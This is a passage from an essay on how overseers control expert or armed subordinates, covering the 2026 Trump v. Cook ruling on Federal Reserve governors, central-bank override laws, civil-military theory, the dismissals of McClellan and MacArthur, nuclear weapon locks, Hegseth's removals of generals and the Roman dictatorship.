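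Cook won 5–4, which would have surprised anyone who had read only *Slaughter*. The court upheld the Fed's protection as constitutional, although the government had not challenged it. Roberts relied on the history of the First and Second Banks of the United States, which Congress chartered in 1791 and 1816 and which were largely free of presidential control. He placed the Fed in the same tradition of keeping monetary policy away from politics. Justice Clarence Thomas objected in dissent that those banks did not officially set monetary policy or regulate other banks. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, also dissenting, asked how history could support both a categorical rule and an exception to it. The exception is probably easier to defend with the economic argument about broken promises than with the history of two banks that closed long ago.

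The government argued that "for cause" gave Cook very little protection. It said that courts could not review the president's finding of cause, that any concern about a governor's conduct, ability, fitness or competence was enough, and that no court could keep her in her post during the lawsuit. Roberts replied that accepting any one of these arguments would turn the protection into something close to employment at will. The parts do depend on each other, since a strict definition of cause would do little for a governor if no judge could apply it, as would a court victory after three years if someone else had been voting on interest rates in her place.

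The court then decided the case on a narrow ground. Trump had not given Cook proper notice of the charges or a chance to answer them, and under older precedents an official with a fixed term and protection from dismissal has a right to both. An exchange of documents could be enough, without a trial, but she had to receive some explanation of the evidence, a way to respond and a deadline. The court rejected the government's suggestion that Trump's social media post had given her notice.

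Roberts left "cause" undefined but set a "substantial threshold" for it. A court should consider how serious the alleged misconduct is, how closely it relates to the governor's work, and whether the charge shows she is unfit or the president just wants a more congenial replacement. Without such limits, Roberts wrote, any misstep could become a pretext for removal, and governors would know it when they decided how to vote.

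The court left open whether Cook committed fraud, since it did not have the mortgage documents. It also left open whether fraud before taking office would be sufficient cause, though it rejected Cook's argument that private conduct from before her appointment could never count. A footnote confirmed that Trump could try again to remove her. The law firm Jones Day (2026) notes that *Slaughter* did not directly settle whether lower-ranking officers and civil servants can keep their protections. Roberts also declined to promise that Congress could give the Fed new regulatory powers with little connection to monetary policy.

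Thomas thought the whole exception was wrong, because the framers chose government by the people over government by unaccountable experts. Cook's claim to her seat rested on the fact that Congress had created the post, set its term and limited the president's power to end it early. It did not rest on superior knowledge, so Estlund's argument that knowing more about inflation does not entitle anyone to rule does not defeat it. The case was a dispute between two overseers, the president and Congress, which Congress can still settle by legislation. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) notes that Congress could list the permitted causes, specify how a hearing must work, or drop the protection altogether.

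### The second attempt

CBS News' *Trump mounts new effort to oust Lisa Cook from Fed board* reported that the White House told Cook in August 2026 that Trump was considering firing her. On 7 October Trump signed a memorandum creating a "committee of inquiry". Roberts's opinion had used that phrase for the formal committee President Taft convened before dismissing two members of a customs board, an example of more procedure than the law requires.

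The stated procedures of Trump's committee also exceed the court's minimum. The Pulse of NH's *Trump announces committee to investigate Federal Reserve’s Lisa Cook* reports that Cook may submit argument, written evidence and witness statements, and that her lawyer may question her at a closed, transcribed hearing. The committee then gives Trump written findings and a recommendation on whether there is cause to remove her.

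But its members are Kevin Hassett, Trump's chief economic adviser; Andrea Lucas, whom he appointed to lead another agency; and Keith Sonderling, his choice for labor secretary. Trump, who called for Cook's resignation before hearing any defence, makes the final decision, and removing her would give him a board seat to fill. According to The Straits Times' *Trump renews bid to fire Fed’s Cook with fresh White House inquiry*, Cook has always voted with the majority of the rate-setting committee, which raised rates in September under Warsh, Trump's appointee.

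The committee moved its hearing from 5 November to 14 December. The Los Angeles Times' *Federal Reserve’s Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026) reported that on 17 November Cook's lawyers said she would not attend and called the committee a façade for a decision already made. The White House had already warned that it might draw "adverse inferences" if she stayed away. Both sides had asked the district judge to pause the lawsuit, according to Raw Story's *Trump sics ‘committee of inquiry’ on Lisa Cook* (2026), and Cook was still in office in mid-November.

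A right to be heard is a weak protection if the president has already decided, but it still has some value because he must put his reasons in writing before he acts, and a judge can compare them with the documents. Cook's lawyers say she described one of the two properties, a condominium in Georgia, as a vacation home, according to the National Law Review's *Trump Committee to Hold Hearing on Possible Removal of Lisa D. Cook*. A court can check that claim without knowing anything about monetary policy, but it would have much more trouble assessing a charge of incompetence.

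### Overruling the bank in the open

In Australia the government can overrule the central bank's decision without dismissing its officials. Under section 11 of the Reserve Bank Act 1959, if the government and the Reserve Bank disagree about policy, the treasurer and the bank's board must first try to reach agreement. If they fail, the board gives the treasurer a written statement of its position. The treasurer may then ask the governor-general, who acts on ministers' advice, to issue an order setting the policy. The government must tell the bank that it accepts responsibility for that policy. The treasurer must also put the order, the government's explanation and the board's statement before both houses of Parliament within fifteen sitting days.

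The power came out of a 1931 dispute in which the bankers may well have been wrong. During the Depression, the board of the publicly owned Commonwealth Bank refused to finance the Labor government's plans to expand credit. Most economists would now regard tight credit in a depression as a mistake, though the government's plans had problems too. After the Second World War, Parliament gave the government the final say, and Parliament later required both sides of a dispute to be published.

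No treasurer has ever used section 11. In 2023 an independent review of the Reserve Bank recommended abolishing it, on the grounds that it weakened the bank's independence. Treasurer Jim Chalmers introduced a bill to do so, but two former treasurers from opposing parties, Peter Costello and Paul Keating, objected. The basic case for keeping the power is that voters will hold the government responsible for the economy anyway, so it needs a lawful way to act in an emergency, and an order laid before Parliament is better than a private threat. In September 2024 the Greens demanded that Chalmers use the power to cut interest rates in return for their votes on the bill. He refused. Parliament passed the reforms that November but kept the power.

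The Greens' demand is a fair argument against section 11, because a standing power to overrule the bank gives politicians something to bargain with. No treasurer has ever used the power, and it is hard to tell why. Perhaps treasurers think using it would do them too much political harm, as the law's drafters presumably hoped. The board may also sometimes give way before anyone mentions section 11, in which case there would be no order for Parliament to see.

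Britain has a narrower version. Under the Bank of England Act 1998, the Treasury may, after consulting the governor, issue an order directing the Bank on monetary policy, but only if the public interest and "extreme economic circumstances" require it. The order lapses after 28 days unless both houses of Parliament approve it, and after three months in any case. No government has used this power either. The time limit is a sensible addition because a government that wants to keep setting interest rates has to justify it again.

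### What followed political pressure

President Richard Nixon used persuasion and threats to influence Arthur Burns, who became chairman of the Fed in 1970, because he could not freely dismiss him and had no power like Australia's to override the central bank. The economist Burton Abrams found in the White House tapes that Nixon repeatedly urged Burns to loosen policy before the 1972 election. In December 1971 Burns telephoned Nixon to report a cut in one of the Fed's interest rates, and Nixon encouraged him to push his colleagues further. Nixon's aides also planted a false story that Burns was seeking a pay rise. Consumer prices rose about 3 percent in 1972 and 11 percent in 1974.

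Nixon's pressure was only one of several causes of the inflation. Price controls held down inflation in 1972 and released it later, and oil prices soared after the embargo of 1973. Burns also doubted that higher interest rates could stop inflation without too much economic harm. In a 1979 lecture, he argued that the Fed had the power to stop the inflation early but that the political climate had held it back. Even so, Burns's legal protection from dismissal did not make him independent in practice.

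The economist Thomas Drechsel tried to estimate the effect of such pressure more generally. He used archives to count personal contacts between presidents and Fed officials from 1933 to 2016, and found about 160 under Nixon but six under Bill Clinton. Since presidents also call the Fed for innocent reasons, such as a banking crisis, Drechsel used the Nixon episode to identify pressure. He assumed that pressure on Burns explains an unusual burst of contacts, then used a statistical model to trace what happened to prices and output after similar movements in the data. He estimates that half as much pressure as Nixon's, kept up for six months, eventually raises the price level by roughly 8 percent, with no gain in output. The result resembles the inflation bias in Barro and Gordon's model. But the estimate relies heavily on one president, and it will be too high if some of the inflation attributed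 to Nixon's pressure had other causes.

Turkey offers a more direct test of dismissal. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, who believes that high interest rates cause inflation, removed Governor Murat Çetinkaya in July 2019 after he resisted cutting them. Erdoğan removed the next governor in November 2020 and that governor's replacement, Naci Ağbal, in March 2021, two days after Ağbal raised the main rate to 19 percent. The overnight decree included no reason. In late 2021 Ağbal's successor cut the rate to 14 percent, although inflation was already close to 20 percent. Official inflation reached 36 percent that December and 85 percent in October 2022.

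Euro-area inflation peaked in the same month at just under 11 percent, so the energy shock cannot account for most of Turkey's inflation. The sequence of events also makes the cause fairly clear. Erdoğan removed a governor for raising rates, and the replacement cut them while inflation was rising. In January 2022 Erdoğan also replaced the head of the statistics office, a few weeks after the office published the 36 percent figure. He changed course after winning re-election in 2023, and new governors raised the interest rate from 8.5 to 50 percent. Inflation was still 44 percent at the end of 2024.

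### Who decides, and at what cost

The harm in Turkey took time to appear. After Çetinkaya's dismissal, inflation fell from about 16 percent to below 9 percent within a few months, partly because prices were being compared with those during a currency crisis a year earlier. A voter judging by results that autumn might have thought Erdoğan was right. Publicity therefore protects a central bank less than the Australian procedure might suggest. A treasurer who openly orders a rate cut before an election may benefit politically from cheaper loans before anyone feels the inflation. Publishing the board's objections at the same time helps because opponents and lenders can act on the warning without waiting for the price figures.

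Overruling a decision is usually safer than dismissing the person who made it. When the Australian government overrules its central bank by order, the government is responsible for the policy, and the experts remain in place to criticise it. After a dismissal, the president can claim that the new governor is exercising independent judgment, and the other governors have learned that they may be dismissed for a vote the president dislikes. But overruling decisions doesn't deal with an official who takes bribes, so a legislature also needs some way to remove people. The investigators should not depend on the person who wants the vacancy, and the main weakness of Trump's committee is that they do.

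A public procedure for overruling a central bank does not stop a government from pressing it privately. Nixon would have had little reason to submit a formal order to Congress when he could telephone Burns. The procedure protects the bank only if officials can refuse informal demands and tell the government to use the formal route. They are more likely to do so if the government cannot easily fire them, so Australia's public override and America's protection against dismissal would probably work better together.

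All of this takes time. Cook had kept her seat for almost fifteen months after Trump first tried to dismiss her. That delay is valuable if she is innocent, but it would be far too long if a governor were selling secrets to traders. The Fed can tolerate it because each governor has only one of twelve votes on interest rates, whereas a president who distrusts a general in wartime cannot wait that long.

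## Civilian leaders and generals: Lincoln, Truman and control of nuclear weapons

An American president can quickly relieve a general of command, since generals have none of the legal protection that kept Lisa Cook on the Federal Reserve Board. Knowing when to do so is harder, because a president without military training cannot easily tell whether a general who says an attack would fail is right, mistaken or too cautious. The general also commands the troops. The political scientist Peter Feaver (1996), in *The Civil-military Problematique*, described the basic problem as reconciling a military strong enough to do whatever civilians ask with one obedient enough to do only what they authorise.

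American presidents have had difficulty getting honest advice from commanders and then getting those commanders to carry out decisions they think foolish. These are more ordinary problems than a coup. Armies have overthrown many governments, but no American general has seriously tried to.

### Three accounts of civilian control

Samuel Huntington's *The Soldier and the State* (1957), which still shapes what American officers learn, argues that elected leaders should decide whom to fight and how much to spend, but leave officers to decide how to fight. In return, officers should stay out of politics. Huntington called this *objective control*. Like the split between the British Treasury and the Bank of England, it is attractive because it spares ministers from judging plans they do not understand.

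Eliot Cohen, a scholar of strategy, argued almost the opposite in *Supreme Command* (2002). He studied Abraham Lincoln, Georges Clemenceau, Winston Churchill and David Ben-Gurion as war leaders, and found that all four questioned their generals constantly, often about details. Cohen called this an "unequal dialogue", in which both sides speak bluntly and often but the civilian has the last word. He favored it mainly because military means affect political ends. Bombing a bridge that leads to China, for example, is a political decision as well as a technical one.

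Feaver's book *Armed Servants* (2003) treats the general as an agent in the economists' sense. According to *Agency Theory*, an assessment of the book, he calls obedience "working" and disobedience "shirking". Shirking includes working hard towards goals the civilians did not choose. Officers want honour, autonomy and particular policies, especially policies that give them overwhelming force and do not risk their lives needlessly. They decide whether to obey by estimating whether civilians will detect disobedience and punish it.

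Suppose a general says he needs another 50,000 men before he can attack. On Huntington's account, the president should supply the men or give up the attack, because estimating troop needs is the general's job. Cohen would have the president ask how the general arrived at 50,000, and then get a second opinion from another general. Feaver would also have the president ask what the general gains from a high estimate. A commander has reason to exaggerate, since few people would blame him for having too many men.

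### When obedience pays

Feaver's condition, slightly simplified, fits on one line. A general obeys when

$$d \times p \times C > G$$

Here $d$ is the chance that civilians discover disobedience, $p$ is the chance that they punish it once they know, $C$ is what the punishment costs the general, and $G$ is what he gains by disobeying. Economists usually assume that punishment follows automatically. Feaver dropped that assumption, because civilians may not dare to punish a popular general. With invented numbers, and a gain of 10 from disobeying, the condition works out as follows:

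| General | $d$ | $p$ | $C$ | Expected punishment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.5 | 0.8 | 50 | 20 | Obeys |
| Popular | 0.5 | 0.3 | 50 | 7.5 | Disobeys |
| Popular, closely watched | 0.8 | 0.3 | 50 | 12 | Obeys |
| Famous, near retirement | 1 | 1 | 8 | 8 | Disobeys |

Closer monitoring can make up for a weak threat of punishment. Civilians can hold hearings and audits, or rely on journalists and rival services to raise the alarm. But monitoring does not deter a famous general at the end of his career. He disobeys even though he knows civilians will see everything and punish him, because dismissal would do him little harm and might make him a hero.

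Honour lowers $G$ in the formula. If the popular general finds disobedience so shameful that it is worth only 4 to him, an expected punishment of 7.5 is more than enough to deter him. Feaver's theory therefore includes the professional ethic that Huntington relied on, as one influence among several. Feaver also accepts that civilians can punish soldiers only if soldiers are willing to submit to punishment. ACOUP's *Collections* (2025), an essay on American civil-military relations, argues more generally that laws restrain armed people only as far as those people collectively agree to be restrained.

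Punishing generals more harshly to get obedience can impair their judgment. In *Rulers and Generals*, a formal model of wartime command, leaders infer a general's competence from the results of battles. Generals who expect severe punishment if they lose their commands may ignore what they know about the state of the war. Good and bad generals then make the same choices, so the leader cannot tell from the results who is competent.

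Heavy monitoring can do similar damage. Blankshain (2020), in *A Primer on US Civil–Military Relations for National Security Practitioners*, describes the political scientist Risa Brooks's study of planning for the aftermath of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Civilians clearly dominated the officers, but the civilians' efforts to ensure compliance cut short discussion and narrowed the range of advice.

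### The right to be wrong

Feaver meant his condition to apply to foolish orders as well as wise ones. In a democracy, he wrote, civilians "have the right to be wrong". He and the historian Richard Kohn explain the phrase in a 2021 article that the National Defense University assigns to senior officers. Civilian authority comes from the voters, who can choose and remove politicians, and does not depend on politicians being wiser than generals. Estlund gives much the same answer to experts who claim to know best.

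A president has the right to make the final decision and to insist on seeing a workable plan for the option he prefers, even if his advisers think it is a mistake. Without a plan, he cannot find out how difficult that option would be. An adviser who leaves it off the list has partly made the decision for him. Feaver and Kohn are wary of the phrase "best military advice" for this reason. Generals usually mean it innocently, but civilians hear a demand to accept the only plan on offer.

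Soldiers suffer, and sometimes die, when civilian leaders exercise their right to be wrong. Feaver (2025) acknowledged in *Right or Wrong?* that this right strains military professionalism, but argued that a republic does better even with "foolish working" than with "enlightened shirking". That seems wrong in some cases, but it is much more plausible as a general rule. If officers obey only the orders they agree with, civilians have no control when the two disagree. An officer who is certain that he knows better may also be mistaken. The rule has a legal limit, because American officers swear loyalty to the Constitution and must refuse unlawful orders.

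### Lincoln and McClellan

Lincoln's only military experience before the Civil War was less than three months in the Illinois militia, and he saw no fighting. George McClellan had graduated second in his class at West Point, and the Army had sent him to Europe to study the Crimean War. In July 1861, after the Union lost the first major battle of the war at Bull Run, Lincoln put McClellan in charge of the army defending Washington. In November he made him general-in-chief.

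McClellan turned a beaten force into a well-trained army and then hesitated to use it. In August 1861 he thought the Confederates facing Washington had 100,000 men, and by the autumn 150,000. They had around 45,000. Allan Pinkerton, the detective who ran McClellan's spies, supplied many of the inflated estimates, though McClellan's first figures came before most of Pinkerton's. A year later at Antietam, McClellan believed he faced 120,000 men when Robert E. Lee had about 40,000. He gave similar numbers in private letters to his wife, so he probably believed them. Lincoln therefore relied on a general who was himself badly misinformed for information about the enemy.

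Lincoln set out to learn more about war. In January 1862 he borrowed a textbook on strategy from the Library of Congress. He spent long hours in the War Department's telegraph office reading messages from all his armies. When McClellan caught typhoid that winter, Lincoln asked the Army's quartermaster general, Montgomery Meigs, what to do, and then called in two of McClellan's subordinates to discuss an offensive. In February he sent McClellan a short list of questions about their rival plans, including which would take more time and money, make victory more certain, and make retreat easier. Lincoln promised to give way if the answers were satisfactory, and he did give way, though he still had doubts. A month later, twelve of McClellan's generals voted 8 to 4 for his plan.

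Better evidence came in March, when the Confederates abandoned their lines west of Washington. Visitors found logs painted to look like cannon and camps that were much too small for the army McClellan had described.

Although Lincoln could not count the Confederate troops, he could check McClellan's figures for the Union army. In April McClellan complained that he would have only 85,000 men. Lincoln replied that McClellan's own returns showed 108,000 and asked him to explain the difference of 23,000. In July Lincoln visited the army in Virginia and asked McClellan and five of his senior commanders much the same questions. They disagreed about whether the army could safely withdraw. After the trip Lincoln calculated that about 160,000 men had joined McClellan's army and 86,500 were still there, and that battle losses explained less than a third of the difference.

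Anyone could have done these sums. If a general is badly wrong about numbers the president can check, the president has some reason to distrust the numbers he cannot check. This gives an overseer without expert knowledge somewhere to start, though the inference is not certain, since a commander might keep poor records and still have excellent scouts.

Lincoln reduced McClellan's authority gradually. In March 1862 he removed him as general-in-chief but left him in command of his army. That September, after another general's defeat, Lincoln put McClellan in charge of the combined forces around Washington over the objections of much of the cabinet, because nobody else could reorganise the troops so quickly. McClellan stopped Lee at Antietam on 17 September, then waited more than five weeks before crossing the Potomac after him. Lincoln wrote to him in October, pointing out that McClellan was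 nearer to Richmond than Lee was and asking whether he was being too cautious. Lincoln signed the order removing him on 5 November. Some officers talked of marching on Washington, but McClellan handed over his command and went home.

The results only partly vindicate Lincoln. McClellan's replacement, Ambrose Burnside, lost more than 12,000 men at Fredericksburg five weeks later, and the next commander, Joseph Hooker, also suffered a serious defeat. Lincoln had made mistakes too. That spring he had diverted troops from McClellan to trap Stonewall Jackson in the Shenandoah Valley, and Jackson got away. Lincoln had learned enough to recognise a general who would not fight, but it is harder to tell in advance which general will fight well. He chose Ulysses Grant mainly because Grant kept winning. Even so, Secretary of War Edwin Stanton had sent an official, Charles Dana, to Grant's headquarters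 to report on him.

### Truman and MacArthur

Harry Truman faced a general with a far stronger record. Douglas MacArthur had been one of the leading commanders in the Pacific war and governed occupied Japan, and he took command of the United Nations forces after North Korea invaded the South in June 1950. Trouble began that month. MacArthur had authority to bomb targets south of the 38th parallel, but he ordered attacks north of it before asking permission, as Stout (2014) recounts in *(W)Archives*. In September he landed troops behind enemy lines at Inchon, despite doubts among the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services. The landing was a great success, and the chiefs were slow to challenge him afterwards.

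Truman flew to Wake Island in the Pacific to meet MacArthur on 15 October. Bradley (1950) compiled an account of the talks, *Substance of Statements Made at Wake Island Conference on 15 October 1950*, from notes the visitors from Washington had kept. Truman asked about the chances of Chinese or Soviet intervention, and MacArthur said they were very small. He thought China could get only 50,000 or 60,000 men across the Yalu River, and that American aircraft would slaughter them if they advanced. Dean Rusk, an assistant secretary of state at the talks, recorded a related opinion, apparently also MacArthur's, that China would not declare war without assurances of Russian support. Truman then told the public that the meeting had shown a "very complete unanimity of view" (Truman Library, 1950).

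Chinese troops began crossing the Yalu four days later. They attacked, withdrew into the hills, and waited while MacArthur prepared what he hoped would be the final offensive. It began on 24 November, and the next day a Chinese force of roughly 300,000 counterattacked. It drove the UN army out of North Korea and took Seoul in early January. A White House memorandum also dated 25 November, reproduced in Teaching American History's *Memorandum Regarding October 15 Meeting with MacArthur* (1950), records MacArthur's earlier assurance that the Chinese would not attack.

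But MacArthur was not alone in this error. Three days before the Wake meeting, the Central Intelligence Agency had judged a full-scale Chinese intervention unlikely that year, and officials in Washington had discounted a warning from China, sent through the Indian ambassador. A second opinion would not have helped Truman much, because most of his experts shared the mistake. The central banks likewise shared a mistake when inflation rose in 2021.

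The experts became more worried after the first Chinese attacks but let the November offensive go ahead. General Matthew Ridgway later recalled asking, in early December, why the Joint Chiefs did not simply tell MacArthur what to do. Hoyt Vandenberg, the head of the Air Force, answered that MacArthur would not obey. In Feaver's terms, everyone involved seemed to know that the chance of punishment had fallen close to zero.

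MacArthur's public defiance made the problem harder to ignore. On 6 December Truman ordered officials and commanders to clear public statements on foreign policy with Washington. On 20 March 1951 the chiefs told MacArthur that the president was preparing to propose negotiations. Four days later MacArthur issued his own statement, belittling China's military power, hinting at extending the war to Chinese territory and offering to meet the enemy commander. In a reply quoted by UPI, the chiefs reminded him of the December order and told him to report any request for an armistice to them immediately. Then, on 5 April, the Republican leader in the House, Joseph Martin, made public a letter from MacArthur supporting the use of Chinese Nationalist troops against the Communists. The Truman Library (1951) lists the December order, the reprimand and the letter among the documents behind the dismissal.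 *Toward a Theory of Civil–Military Punishment* (Bessner and Lorber, 2012) treats this as a case in which there is little doubt that insubordination occurred.

Truman consulted George Marshall, the secretary of defense, and Omar Bradley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, rather than try to win a military argument with MacArthur by himself. Both were five-star generals like MacArthur, and Marshall had led the Army during the Second World War. The chiefs met on 8 April and agreed, on purely military grounds, that MacArthur should be removed. Truman dismissed him on 11 April. In testimony quoted by The Freeman in 1952, Bradley said that MacArthur was out of sympathy with the decision to limit the war to Korea, and that this would make it hard for him to carry out orders.

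Gallup found that about two-thirds of Americans disapproved of the decision, and New York gave MacArthur an enormous parade. Truman's approval rating, already below 30 percent, sank to 22 percent by early 1952. MacArthur therefore resembled the famous general in the table, for whom dismissal is a fairly mild punishment. History News Network's *Why Did Truman Fire MacArthur?* argues that MacArthur's popularity partly explains Truman's long delay, but that Truman's own ideas about how politicians should treat generals held him back more.

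Two Senate committees then held hearings from 3 May to 27 June, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*. MacArthur claimed that the chiefs had agreed with his strategy, but they contradicted him one after another. When senators asked him about defending Europe from a Soviet attack, he replied that this was outside his area. The answer hurt his case, because extending the war to China would have left fewer forces to defend Europe. Censors removed Vandenberg's testimony about how small the Air Force was, so the public never heard one of the strongest arguments for a limited war.

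Korean War Online, which carries a chapter of the Army's official history, says the inquiry concluded that Truman had acted within his powers and that MacArthur and the chiefs had no serious disagreement about strategy in Korea. The second conclusion contradicts much of the testimony, and both probably come from a group of Republican senators rather than the full committees. The chiefs also had their own reasons to support the president they served. *The Korean War*, a study of MacArthur's successors Ridgway and Mark Clark, says that both disliked the limits on the war but kept their reservations to themselves. Professional soldiers probably supported the limits less than the hearings suggested, but they firmly supported the narrower view that a commander should not campaign in public against the policy he is carrying out.

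### Control that does not depend on obedience

Truman could dismiss MacArthur and accept the political damage. But if a general used a nuclear weapon without permission, the harm would happen before anybody could dismiss him, so the threat of punishment is not much use.

In 1946 Congress put American nuclear weapons in the custody of a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission. During the 1950s the armed forces took over most of them and stationed many at allied bases in Europe. Members of Congress toured some of these bases in late 1960 with Harold Agnew, a physicist from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. Agnew later described allied aircraft loaded with American nuclear bombs and guarded by a lone young American sentry. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered coded locks for the American weapons in Europe.

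The lock, called a *permissive action link*, blocks a step in arming the weapon until somebody enters the right code. Later versions use longer codes and disable the weapon after several wrong guesses. Unlike anything in Feaver's formula for punishment, the lock removes the gain from disobeying, because a soldier without the code cannot make the weapon explode.

The two-person rule protects against one disobedient or unstable individual. In a control centre for Minuteman missiles, two officers have to turn their keys at almost the same moment, and the switches are too far apart for one person to reach both. A second crew elsewhere normally has to do the same. Suppose one officer in a thousand would attempt an unauthorised launch. If officers' intentions are independent, only one crew in a million would have two such officers. But if the same forged order would deceive both, the second officer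 adds very little protection.

Locks and extra keys can also stop a launch that the president has ordered. In an earlier book, *Guarding the Guardians* (1992), Feaver called this the "always/never dilemma": leaders want weapons that always work on a valid order and never work without one. If only the president can release the codes, an enemy could prevent retaliation by killing the president or cutting communications. President Eisenhower therefore gave some commanders advance permission to use nuclear weapons if they came under attack and could not reach him. During the Cold War, the Navy had no coded locks on its submarine missiles and relied on crew members acting together. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman officer, said the Air Force once set the codes guarding its missiles to eight zeros to avoid delaying a launch, but the Air Force has denied this.

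The locks on nuclear weapons do not restrain the president, who can order a launch without anyone else's agreement. In 1973 Major Harold Hering, a trainee missile officer, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force removed him from the course and later discharged him. The locks also depend on engineers at the weapons laboratories, who could build a device that soldiers at a base could not defeat. The locks would offer much less protection if the soldiers understood them better than the engineers did.

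### Objections to leaving professionals alone

Kennedy's order is hard to fit into Huntington's division of labour. A lock inside a bomb determines who can start a nuclear war, even though it looks like a technical matter for officers. As Feaver and Kohn say in the National Defense University reading, civilians decide where the line between civilian and military questions lies at any given time. Officers who learned Huntington's version tend to regard it as meddling when civilians move that line.

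Part of Huntington's argument is also nearly circular. He defined a highly professional officer corps as one that is ready to obey any legitimate civilian government, so it is no surprise that professional officers obey. His theory is more informative as a bargain in which officers obey because civilians give them autonomy, but then it looks much like Feaver's. *Agency Theory* also mentions Kohn's objection that leaving soldiers alone gives civilians less control over military affairs. Huntington's main prediction, that the United States would have to adopt the conservative values of its army to survive the Cold War, failed too. The country expanded civil rights and social welfare, and outlasted the Soviet Union.

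Successful wartime presidents have not followed Huntington's advice. Ashbrook Center's *Civilian Rumsfeld* points out that Lincoln and Franklin Roosevelt interfered extensively with military operations. To the complaint that civilian meddling lost the Vietnam War, it replies that both the policy and the strategy were bad. But as Blankshain notes, Cohen chose a handful of cases in which he thought interference had worked, so they show that it can help but little about how often it does. A president with less patience or curiosity than Lincoln might do better to follow Huntington. Lincoln gave Grant much more freedom than McClellan, so how closely a president should question a general probably depends on the general's record.

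### The dismissals of 2025–26

Pete Hegseth, who became secretary of defense in January 2025, presents his removal of senior officers as a defence of civilian control. The Los Angeles Times' *Hegseth confirms that the U.S. military will cut 20% of its generals* (2026) reports that he and President Trump have fired or pushed into retirement more than two dozen military leaders. In a speech on 30 September 2026, Hegseth said he had fired about 10 percent of generals and admirals and cut their posts by another 10 percent (Gulf News, *Hegseth says US cut number of generals, admirals by 20 per cent*). But as of July 2026, he had replaced many officers without reducing their total number. The Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa's *Масови съкращения в Пентагона, Хегсет уволни генерали и обеща безкомпромисна армия* cites Defense Department figures of 851 generals and admirals on active duty that month,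 against 848 a year earlier.

Hegseth has a fair argument for some of this. When Trump dismissed General Charles Q. Brown as chairman of the Joint Chiefs in February 2025, Hegseth said a president should be able to pick his own adviser. Truman removed MacArthur partly because MacArthur opposed his policy, so a president doesn't abuse his power just by wanting commanders who will carry out his policy willingly.

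But Truman could point to specific orders that MacArthur had ignored. The Joint Chiefs supported the dismissal, and senators questioned both sides under oath within a month. Hegseth has explained few of his removals, according to CBS News' *Here are the military and civilian leaders who've been fired, forced out*. Critics therefore rely largely on anonymous officials for accounts of his motives. The Romanian broadcaster Știrile ProTV's *„Curățenie” masivă la Pentagon*, relaying a New York Times investigation, reports that he has removed or blocked the promotion of more than 80 officers. According to the Times, more than half of the officers affected by the dismissals were women or people of colour. Military officials told the newspaper that political agreement mattered more than performance. These officials may have grievances, but Hegseth could answer them by giving his reasons.

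The case of Lieutenant General Jeffrey Kruse, who ran the Defense Intelligence Agency, bears most directly on the quality of advice. In June 2025 American forces bombed Iran's nuclear sites. According to CBS News, news outlets reported an initial assessment by his agency that the strikes had set back Iran's nuclear programme by only months, and Kruse lost his job that August. This sequence does not prove that he lost his job because of the assessment, and officials may have been angrier about the leak than about the estimate. Other officers could still become more cautious in their advice without such proof.

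The threat of punishment that makes officers obey can also lead them to tell a president what he wants to hear. Suppose that giving an honest but unwelcome estimate is worth 6 to an intelligence chief, in the units of the earlier table. If she thinks it carries a one-in-five chance of dismissal, which she counts as a loss of 50, the expected loss is 10 and she will soften the estimate. Lincoln had a general who told him things he did not want to hear, but a president who punishes unwelcome estimates will get errors that favour what he already believes, and he will have less reason to look for them.

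Not every removal fits this pattern. On 28 October 2026 Hegseth fired Lieutenant General Brett Sylvia, the Joint Staff's head of plans. Early reports gave no clear reason, and *Hegseth fires top military planner* (Cook, 2026) noted that Sylvia was the second officer to lose that post in little more than a year. *Senior US general fired, accused of leaking classified information* (Stewart, 2026) then reported that he was accused of leaking. Leaking secrets would justify firing a planner whatever his politics, and El Cronista's *The ‘Pentagon purge’ explained* treats the case as an exception because the Pentagon gave a reason. In November The Daily Beast's *Pentagon Pete’s Secret Plot Against Top General Exposed* relayed a Washington Post report that the military was preparing criminal charges, though people familiar with the matter doubted that Sylvia had passed on classified details.

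Dan Driscoll, who resigned as Army secretary at the end of the summer, told Trump that the removals had damaged morale and efforts to modernise the Army, according to Știrile ProTV. Digi24's *Haos la Pentagon* (2026) reports that Trump was worried by what he heard. Driscoll had clashed with Hegseth, however, so he is hardly a neutral witness. The war with Iran has also lasted longer than the administration expected, but wars can go badly for many reasons, so this alone doesn't show that the removals were to blame.

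If officers are holding back advice, outsiders will have trouble detecting it, just as they could not see Ridgway's private doubts about Korea. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican on the Armed Services Committee, told the Los Angeles Times that cutting a top-heavy command might have some validity, but he wanted to see Hegseth's reasoning first. His committee could ask for that reasoning in hearings like those of 1951, and question the officers who stayed as well as those who left.

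## Soldiers who took power: the Roman dictatorship and the Mamluks

McClellan and MacArthur commanded large armies, but both went home when a president dismissed them. Roman commanders and the slave-soldiers of medieval Egypt also obeyed their governments for long periods, but some of them eventually took power for themselves. Their histories help explain why armed people obey when no stronger force is there to make them.

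### The Roman dictator

The Roman Republic divided power among elected magistrates who served for one year. The two most senior, the consuls, commanded the armies and could obstruct each other, which was dangerous in an emergency. The Senate, a council mostly of former magistrates, could then advise the consuls to name a *dictator*, a single man to take charge of one task. A consul could choose almost anyone except himself. In 249 BC a consul who resented the Senate's advice named his own freed slave, who soon had to step down.

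Devereaux (2022), in *The Roman Dictatorship*, counts about 85 dictatorships between 501 and 202 BC. Rome usually appointed a dictator to fight a war, but some dictators only held elections while the consuls were away, and one refilled the Senate after Hannibal's army killed many of its members at Cannae. Dictators served until they finished their task or for six months, whichever came first, and none in this period seized control of the state.

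That is a good record, but it does not prove that the risk was tiny. If each dictator had independently faced a 3.5 percent chance of seizing power, there would still have been about a one-in-twenty chance of no seizures in 85 terms. The evidence for the early cases is also poor. Díaz Fernández (2023), in *Mark B. Wilson, Dictator. The Evolution of the Roman Dictatorship*, warns that most of the sources are very late and that their writers interpreted the office in light of the careers of Sulla and Caesar, who revived it in the first century BC.

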